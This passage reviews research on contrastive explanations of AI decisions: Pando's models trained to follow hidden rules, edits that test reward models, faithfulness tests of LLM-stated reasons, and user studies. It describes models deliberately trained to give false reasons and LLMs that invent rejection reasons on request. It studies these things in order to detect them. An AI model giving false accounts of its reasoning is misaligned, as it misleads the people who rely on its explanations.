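Nobody knows the true reasons behind most learned policies' choices, so it is hard to check how often an explanation names the wrong feature. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small language models to follow rules they had generated at random. Each model read ten facts, such as a car's price, colour and condition, and answered yes or no. A small decision tree determined the correct answer from only one to four of those facts. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its assigned rule more than 95% of the time.

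A third of the models learned to give correct reasons with their answers, a third to give none, and a third to give false reasons that cited only facts outside the rule. One large language model tried to write each small model's rule from ten sample answers, and another applied the written rule to 90 further cases. In some versions of the test, the first large model also received the small model's stated reasons or the output of a tool that examines the network's internal calculations. One such tool, relevance patching, traces an answer back through the network and scores how much each fact contributed.

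The table gives accuracy on the 90 cases, followed by an F1 score for naming the right facts, both out of 100. When a model had not learned to give reasons, the researchers prompted it for one.

| What the rule-writer received | No reasons learned | Correct reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 75.0 / 61.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 |
| Ten answers and the model's reasons | 76.4 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
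| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

For models that had learned no reasons, relevance patching raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points but raised the score for naming facts by 16.8. With four-fact rules, the gains were 3.6 and 22.7 points. Predicting an answer requires the cut-offs as well as the facts, so a rule-writer could correctly learn that price matters and still predict badly. The false reasons lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and the naming score by 8.0, so they would have seemed nearly harmless if judged by accuracy alone.

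Apart from relevance patching and a simpler relative of it, no internal tool in the main comparison raised average accuracy by more than half a point over the ten answers alone. Zhong and colleagues looked for the cause in the car models. One of the weak tools, the logit lens, shows what the network would output if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The identity of the fact being scored explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether that fact was in the rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the model had read a fact, and the model reads every fact in the input.

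The gradient, a simpler related method, estimates how much the answer would shift if the network's representation of a word changed slightly. It raised accuracy by about 3 points. The tools that helped were therefore the ones most similar to an editing test. The test conditions were favourable, with named facts, shallow rules and models of only 2 billion parameters, so the weak tools may well do no better on a real policy.

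### Editing the answers that a reward model compares

An analyst can change slack by typing in another number, but must rewrite text to change it. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this for reward models, where the answer with the higher score is the preferred one.

Jiang and colleagues use a list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in both answers and uses them to rewrite the winning answer to be worse on that attribute and the losing answer to be better. This gives 30 edited answers for each comparison. The reward model then compares each edited answer with the unedited version of the other answer. If the preference reverses, the method treats the attribute as strongly relevant to the original choice, and otherwise as weakly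 relevant.

In their illustration, someone asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the winning answer recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend. A vaguer version scores lower but still wins. A version that recommends copying from the friend loses, so harmlessness mattered more to this choice than helpfulness did.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models, using 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They measured how often at least one edit to the winner and at least one edit to the loser reversed the preference. They compared the method with random rewrites by GPT-4o and Polyjuice, an older program for generating edited text.

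| Dataset | Attribute edits | Random rewrites | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 80% | 21% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% | not reported |

The alternative methods could make a winning answer lose but seldom improved a losing answer enough to win. On the helpfulness data, random rewrites made the losing answer win in 23% of comparisons, while the attribute edits did so in 98%. This gap is unsurprising because only the attribute edits came with an instruction to improve the losing answer. HelpSteer2 was harder for every method, perhaps because its answers are much longer and each edit changes a smaller part of them.

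One result helps to confirm that the edits detect real differences between reward models. Only one of the three models, v2, had trained on the harmlessness data. The researchers edited winning answers from that dataset and, for each model, ranked the attributes by how often they reversed a preference. The other two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.16 and 0.10 with v2's. The attributes that most often reversed v2's preferences included harmlessness, sensitivity (whether an answer involves private information) and neutrality.

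Two reward models can also make the same choice on different grounds. In one comparison, the winning answer declined to give private information about a phone number, while the losing answer tried to identify the number's owner. Both v2 and the related model v1 preferred the first answer. The five edits that lowered v1's score most all reversed its preference, including edits that made the answer less polite or less assertive. Of the five that lowered v2's score most, only two reversed its preference, and those concerned sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues concluded that v2 had the more trustworthy basis for its choice, because v1 seemed to respond to manner and helpfulness rather than privacy.

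This conclusion needs some caution because whether an edit reverses a choice also depends on how close the choice was. If v2 preferred the winning answer by a wider margin, fewer edits would reverse its preference even if it valued the same attributes as v1. The researchers also examined changes in score, which are better than counts of reversals for comparing attributes within one model.

The edits also showed that some reward models often prefer a rude answer to the polite original, a fault few people would have thought to look for. Many answers in the harmlessness data avoid a question by asking "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o often made them less polite by inserting "the hell". The researchers collected 110 such pairs and tested five reward models on them. The three small models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of pairs. The two larger models, with 8 billion parameters each, preferred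 it in 30% and 15%.

Most of the edits are less precise than this one. Each is named for the attribute GPT-4o tried to change, but GPT-4o often changed other things as well. For a question about betting on dog fights, the edits to the losing answer for two attributes, avoidance and sensitivity, both added details about how to spot a winning dog. The reward model v2 gave both versions higher scores, but neither attribute describes the change that raised them. The study also did not compare each attribute edit with an irrelevant edit of similar size, which would have shown how much rewriting alone affects the score.

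### Supplying the fact that a model says is missing

Language models can state their own reasons for rejecting a candidate, often citing a fact missing from its description. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by supplying the missing fact and asking the model again. This single-author preprint includes the irrelevant edits that Jiang and colleagues left out.

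In one item, the question was which of two films had the director who died later, and Llama-3.1-8B had to choose from six films with short profiles. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When Rastogi asked which film it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The added sentence came from another film's profile and was not true of this one, but the only reason the model gave for ruling out the film was that the information was missing.

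Adding an unrelated sentence about a season of Chilean football in the same place did not change the choice. Neither sentence changed the choice when Rastogi added it to a film the model had not mentioned. Each repeat was a fresh question that did not include the model's earlier complaint, so the model could not adjust its choice to match that complaint.

Some stated reasons can be shown to be wrong without editing the profile. In about 32% of specific rejections, the fact that the model said was missing was already there. In a pilot with three models, the models explained a rejection by naming a missing fact in 21% of items without prompting and in 73% when asked, so they may compose many of these reasons only to satisfy the request.

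The main experiment used three models, 387 items with four candidates, and 563 items with six. The table shows odds ratios, with *p*-values in brackets, corrected for twelve tests. Each ratio is the number of items in which only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, divided by the number in which only the second did.

| First edit against second edit | Four candidates | Six candidates |
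|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 3.57 (0.021) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (0.243) | 4.40 (0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected against an unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (0.243) | 2.04 (0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected against an unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (0.349) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

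In 25 items only the missing fact changed the choice, and in 7 only the irrelevant sentence did. This ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons mattered. The difference remains significant, before correction, when any one of the three models is left out. But the fact and the irrelevant sentence had the same result in nearly 350 other items, so the effect, if real, appears in a small share of choices.

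Rastogi designed the study to detect a different contrast, between the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence at an unmentioned candidate, with four candidates to choose from. That contrast was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.24). With six candidates it was, but only because of one model, Mistral-7B, without which the uncorrected *p*-value is 0.30. Rastogi also tried three other models on 314 items, and neither comparison of the missing fact with the irrelevant sentence was significant after correction. That test may have been too small to detect an effect of the same size, and all three models belong to the Qwen family or build on it.

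The strongest result came from an irrelevant sentence, not from the stated reason. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate alone in 36 items and to the unmentioned one alone in 9. This is likely because the model names its runner-up when asked what it rejected. Before any edit, the rejected candidate had an average probability of 0.14 and the unmentioned one 0.06, so a smaller disturbance might tip the choice to the rejected candidate. Rastogi could test this idea on only a few items, nearly all from one model, and the results were inconclusive. Either way, a researcher who added the missing fact without an irrelevant sentence for comparison could mistake the effect of placement for an effect of the reason.

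The missing fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in ways other than relevance. The sentence with the missing fact named another candidate in 28% of cases, compared with 4% for the irrelevant one. This does not seem to explain the result, since the odds ratio rose to 4.75 among items where neither sentence named another candidate. Fluency is a more serious concern, because the ratio fell to 2.00 (uncorrected *p* = 0.099) in the third of items where the two sentences were most alike in fluency.

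A software error would have made the findings look stronger. Some responses named the chosen candidate first and the rejected one second, and the program that read them sometimes recorded the second as the choice. It did this in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check against a separate rule. Six of the twelve comparisons would have survived statistical correction with the faulty program, and four did after Rastogi fixed it.

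The reason in an explanation may be true even if the model keeps its choice after receiving the missing fact. In the film example, the question was which director died later, so an early death date should leave the choice unchanged. The fact may also have been one of several things the candidate lacked. Supplying it tests whether it was enough to change the choice, which is a stronger claim than the one in the explanation.

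### Editing inside the network

Neural networks that plan routes do not output reasons for their choices, but researchers can examine the numbers they compute along the way. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) studied three such networks, including POMO and LEHD, which Duan and colleagues imitated with a bank of programs. Among other things, they asked whether LEHD's choice of the next stop takes later stops into account.

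The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a network's future choices from its internal numbers. On problems with 100 stops, a probe on LEHD's second-to-last layer identified the stop after next 86% of the time, the third stop 58% of the time and the fifth 22% of the time. On POMO, accuracy fell much faster for later stops. The LEHD probe still identified the stop after next 68% of the time when LEHD's next stop was not the nearest one, so LEHD's tendency to go to the nearest stop doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy.

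A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The priority code was present in every trace too, and the dispatcher never used it. To find out whether LEHD used the information, Askari and colleagues took its first choice *a* and its second choice *a′* at one point in a route, and worked out where it would go after *a′*. They altered the internal numbers for those later stops along the direction that the probes had learned, without directly altering the numbers for *a* or *a′*. They then measured how the gap between the two choices changed:

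Δ*G* = [*z*\*(*a′*) − *z*\*(*a*)] − [*z*(*a′*) − *z*(*a*)]

Here *z* is the network's score for a stop before the alteration, and *z*\* is its score afterwards. The preference shifted towards *a′*, but not when the researchers made alterations of the same size in random directions or altered stops much further along the route. Since Δ*G* compares the fact with the foil, these results are good evidence that LEHD's choice of *a* rather than *a′* depends partly on the stops that would follow.

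Another test moved the stops themselves, so artificial internal numbers can't explain its results. Moving the stops after *a′* closer together again shifted LEHD towards *a′*, but shifted POMO much less. Moving them further apart had no clear effect, although one would expect it to make *a′* less attractive. The test included only decisions in which *a′* had a probability above 0.2, because LEHD usually has just one plausible choice.

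They also tested how the starting point affected the route. They replaced the network's representation of the start with that of an already visited stop, then compared the rest of the route with the original. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the original order remained and how much appeared in reverse. The angle is measured at the current stop, between the true start and its replacement.

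| Angle | LEHD, same order | LEHD, reversed | POMO, same order | POMO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 90°–120° | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 150°–180° | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

When the replacement lay in roughly the opposite direction, LEHD's new route resembled the reverse of the original more than the original, while POMO's route hardly changed. If both networks pick the same next stop, a driver might ask why the route doesn't go the other way round. "To finish near the start" could be a faithful answer for LEHD but probably not for POMO, which tends to build its routes clockwise. A surrogate trained only on their choices could easily give the same explanation for both.

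### What can go wrong with an edit

The edit that separated slack from the priority code created an impossible job, since the order system would never give a code of 9 to a job with 5 hours of slack. When one feature always determines another, only an impossible candidate can separate them. The contradiction didn't affect the invented dispatcher, which ignored the code. But a network that reads both features would have had no such job in its training data, so its response might reveal little about how it treats ordinary jobs. Routing problems with negative demands raise the same doubt. An analyst can instead look for real exceptions, such as codes that a clerk mistyped, or ask the company to assign random codes to a few jobs.

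Some features cannot change alone because others are calculated from them. If the software defines slack as the time left before the deadline minus the work, shortening A from 4 hours to 2 also raises its slack from 2 hours to 4. With the linear classifier's weights, the reduced work adds 0.5 to A's log-odds and the extra slack subtracts 1.0. Shortening A in the factory would make it less likely to run, although editing work alone would suggest the opposite. Editing work alone tests which inputs the dispatcher reads, while changing both features tests what the foreman could achieve. An explanation should therefore state which features the analyst held fixed.

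An edit that leaves the decision unchanged can also mislead. Suppose a dispatcher treats a job as urgent if it has less than 3 hours of slack or a code above 7. Job A meets both conditions. If the analyst raises only the slack or lowers only the code, the job stays urgent because the other condition still holds. Single edits would suggest that neither feature matters, so the analyst also needs to change both together.

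Finally, an edit can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the feature it targets. The best protection is a set of comparison edits like Rastogi's, where one makes an irrelevant change in the same place and another makes the targeted change elsewhere. Rastogi also repeated every question without an edit and got the same choice for all 1,264 items, so none of the switches came from random variation.

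Alterations inside a network are harder to judge. At the strength used for their main result, Askari and colleagues found that the altered numbers pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction) and that the change was about a quarter as large as the originals. The alteration was therefore moderate, but the network might never produce those numbers on a real problem. The random alterations of equal size are more reassuring, because they disturbed the network as much without shifting its preference.

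If a policy chooses partly at random, as the sample dispatcher does, a single repeat is weak evidence. The analyst should compare the choice probabilities before and after the edit or, if those are unavailable, run both versions of the queue many times.

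## What people learn from contrastive explanations

An explanation can correctly identify what caused the dispatcher's choice and still not help the foreman. Researchers have tested four ways it might help him. He may like the explanation. He may get better at predicting which job the dispatcher will run next. If he can overrule the dispatcher, the explanation may help him make better decisions. He may also learn enough to schedule the jobs himself when the dispatcher breaks down.

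An explanation can help people in one way without helping them in another. A foreman who approves everything a good dispatching policy suggests will make good decisions but may learn nothing. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) explained policies with altered images that would have led to different actions. The images helped participants understand the policies' strategies but did not help them choose a suitable policy for a given task, and participants were not satisfied with the explanations.

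### Liking an explanation

An early survey, reported in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), measured only which explanations people preferred. The 82 participants saw a program that had to cross a small grid without meeting a monster or falling into a trap. From each pair of explanations, they picked the one that helped them more to understand the program. Some explanations listed every expected consequence, while others listed only those that distinguished the program's choice from its second-best option.

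When asked why they preferred some explanations, participants tended to say that those explanations gave ample information and addressed the whole strategy rather than one action. The preference for ample information conflicts with the rationale for contrastive explanations, which are supposed to help by leaving things out. However, the best next move in the grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of that move alone may have seemed trivial. The survey also did not measure whether the preferred explanations improved anyone's understanding.

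More recent results are mixed. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. Designers write down each agent's goals, plans and preferences, so the reasons are available without a surrogate. In his example, a robot fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that Ann, whose office also has coffee, is out. The explanation of why the robot fetched its own card rather than a colleague's has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it prefers using that one.

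Winikoff tested contrastive explanations on a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. He analysed responses from 104 people, who received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, preferred the full version in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two.

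People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who received full explanations. Their median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17. Trust among people who received no explanation fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's. In two scenarios, the no-explanation group was more confident than the full-explanation group that the system had acted correctly. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce confidence. Both systems were behaving properly, so the extra trust was appropriate, but the experiment does not show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a faulty system.

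### Predicting what the policy will do

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) showed participants a position in a maze and a decision tree describing a policy, and asked them to predict where the policy would move. Every leaf in a complete tree gave an action, whereas some leaves in a contrastive tree indicated only that the policy did the same as Alice, a fictional player. Participants had memorised Alice's rule: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

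The researchers used small trees with 4 or 5 leaves and large ones with 9 or 10, in all four combinations. They recruited 87 people but excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can already read such trees. The table shows how often participants predicted the correct move.

| Size of the two trees | Complete | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% |
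| Both large | 90% | 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the results for speed and effort are clearer. When the contrastive tree was large, participants answered faster with the complete tree, whether the complete tree was large or small. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. Narayanan and colleagues found no significant difference on any measure when the contrastive tree was the smaller one, so it had to be about half the size of the complete tree to do as well.

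Contrast did better when people had to work out a policy's priorities. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, introduced Contrastive Highlights, which shows two simulated futures side by side. One begins with the action the policy chose and the other with its second-best action, and the policy makes all later choices in both. To decide which moments to show, the method compares the states reached after *k* steps:

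importance = |V(state after the chosen action) − V(state after the alternative)|

V is the policy's estimate of how good a state is, so the method picks moments when the choice made a large difference.

The researchers compared these clips with reward decomposition and with a combination of the two. Participants had to say which of two reward components a policy gave more weight to, or whether it weighted them equally. In one study, 90 people each saw one type of explanation, and in another, 50 people saw all three. In both studies, participants gave significantly more correct answers with the combination than with either method alone, but their satisfaction did not differ significantly. Reward decomposition gives the reward expected from each component, and the clips show what that looks like in practice.

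In Contrastive Highlights, the program selects both the moments and the foil. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes a closely related method, COViz, which stores the pairs of futures so that a user can view them for any state the policy visited. This would suit a foreman who wants to know about this morning's decision rather than the week's most dramatic one.

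### Accepting the wrong explanation

People can also like an explanation that makes their predictions worse. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree to imitate a policy, then gave a language model the tree's path for one decision and had it explain that decision in ordinary prose. These explanations do not compare the choice with a named foil, but the experiment is relevant to contrastive explanations because it measured prediction and preference separately.

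The policies controlled a medic and an engineer in a simulated rescue. Some explored every room before clearing any rubble, while others cleared rubble as they found it. Sometimes both strategies would lead to the same move. When the engineer was exploring, GPT-4 named the right strategy for 90% of these ambiguous moves when given the tree's path. Given only examples of the policy's past states and actions, it was wrong every time because it assumed the engineer was clearing rubble.

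Twenty-nine participants predicted the next action before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the tree's path, their odds of predicting correctly were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on examples. This suggests that the example-based explanations were worse than none. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds.

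In follow-up interviews, some participants said they knew the example-based explanation did not match the agent's current strategy, but still rated it as equal or better because it could be true of some other policy. A foreman who thinks this way might accept "A had less slack" because it is a sensible reason to run a job, whether or not the dispatcher uses slack. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements in the explanations, and found no significant relation between the statements participants marked and those that were false. User ratings are therefore a poor check on whether an explanation is faithful.

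### Deciding with help and learning to decide alone

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can learn from contrastive explanations. Participants chose which of seven exercises was best for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI suggests pilates. Participants given a one-sided explanation read that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her liking for indoor group activities. Those given a contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

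The program used weights learned from an expert's choices to find the differences worth mentioning, much as the linear classifier does for two jobs. GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

The analysis included 628 participants, each in one of five conditions. Everyone completed 5 tasks alone, then 14 in their assigned condition, then 5 more alone. The AI was wrong by design in 4 of the 14. The table shows the results adjusted for participants' scores on the first 5 tasks.

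| Condition | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 32% | does not apply |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own earlier choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's suggestion with a likely human choice than from one-sided explanations. The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. This is modest, but the participants had seen only 14 explanations. One-sided explanations did not significantly improve later skill compared with no AI.

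Contrastive explanations did not improve AI-assisted decisions over one-sided explanations. Participants got 56% right with contrastive explanations that used a likely human foil and 58% right with one-sided explanations, compared with about 31% without AI. Accepting every AI suggestion would have produced 10 right answers out of 14, or 71%. When the AI was wrong, its help made participants' choices worse. They chose the best exercise 14% of the time with AI, compared with 29% without it.

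Contrastive explanations had little chance to prevent these errors in the experiment, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, and was usually an answer people were even less likely to choose. A correct foil might have alerted people to the AI's mistake, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test this.

How much participants learned had no significant correlation with how competent they felt, and a very weak negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task (*r* = −0.09). Those who felt closer to the AI, a measure that included trust, were more likely to follow it when it was wrong (*r* = 0.22). Contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human choice helped some participants more than others. Those who scored high on a test of willingness to consider evidence against their own beliefs got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for the rest.

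These results come from one task and a test taken immediately afterwards, so the skill may fade. The explanations also contained true facts about exercise. But a foreman who studied a dispatching policy's explanations could just as easily learn its mistakes, such as delaying every job that needs setup.

### Whether people expect the foil

A contrast corrects a misunderstanding only if its foil is something the person might have chosen. Buçinca and colleagues predicted such foils with a linear classifier trained on pairs of chosen and rejected exercises. Twenty people made 100 choices among the seven exercises, which gave 600 pairs. The classifier's AUC was only 0.68, partly because people's choices varied. The program then used the highest-scoring exercise that the AI had not suggested as the foil. This differed from the AI's runner-up in about 37% of cases, so using the runner-up, as engineers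 usually do, would often have answered a question that people were less likely to have. A company could train a similar classifier on its foremen's past schedules.

The benefit of predicting the foil is less certain than the benefit of contrast itself. Participants did better afterwards with a likely human foil than with a random one (47% against 41%), but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09 after correction). Even a random exercise usually met some of the fictional person's needs, so it was not an absurd alternative. People who rejected the AI's suggestion were also more likely to pick the foil if they had seen it, even when the program had chosen it at random.

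Asking people for their own choice gives an exact foil, but they did not learn significantly more this way than from a one-sided explanation. They also felt less competent and less free than they did with a predicted foil, perhaps because the AI seemed to criticise each answer they gave. A foreman who asks "why not B?" offers his foil voluntarily, which may feel different from having to commit to B before every explanation.

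A contrastive explanation can leave out information someone needs if its foil is one they didn't expect. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the contrastive explanation compared a robot flipping a pancake with a spatula to the robot tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, since that was true for both methods. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they had not expected the robot to toss the pancake. They may have wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment rather than waiting.

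People can also know the foil without expecting it. In the maze experiment, 98% of the participants correctly answered a question about Alice's rule halfway through the contrastive trials. But they had learned her rule only for the experiment and had no reason to think the other policy would follow it, so the contrast gave them a rule to remember without correcting a belief they already held.

### Length and the task

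Contrast shortens an explanation most when the full explanation is long. Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans and counted the reasons in both kinds of explanation. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length while the full one kept growing. The largest trees in the maze experiment had only ten leaves, which participants could handle without a contrast. Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive trees might do better when compared with much larger complete trees, but they did not test trees that large.

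The information people can do without depends on their task. To predict a policy's move, someone must know what it does in every relevant situation, including those where it agrees with Alice. A contrastive tree omits the situations where they agree, so the person must remember what the policy does in them. Someone learning why pilates suits Natalie better than resistance training needs only the differences between the two.

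Even a good explanation of the current choice may not help much in predicting the next one. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the tree's path for an agent's current action and asked it to predict the next action. When the agent was about to finish clearing rubble or rescuing someone, GPT-4 was right only 40% of the time. The path described the goal the agent was completing but seldom the one it would pursue afterwards. Similarly, "A had less slack than B" may answer the foreman's question about this morning without telling him whether B or C will run next. To plan the afternoon, he would need the dispatcher's full rule or its ranking of the remaining jobs.
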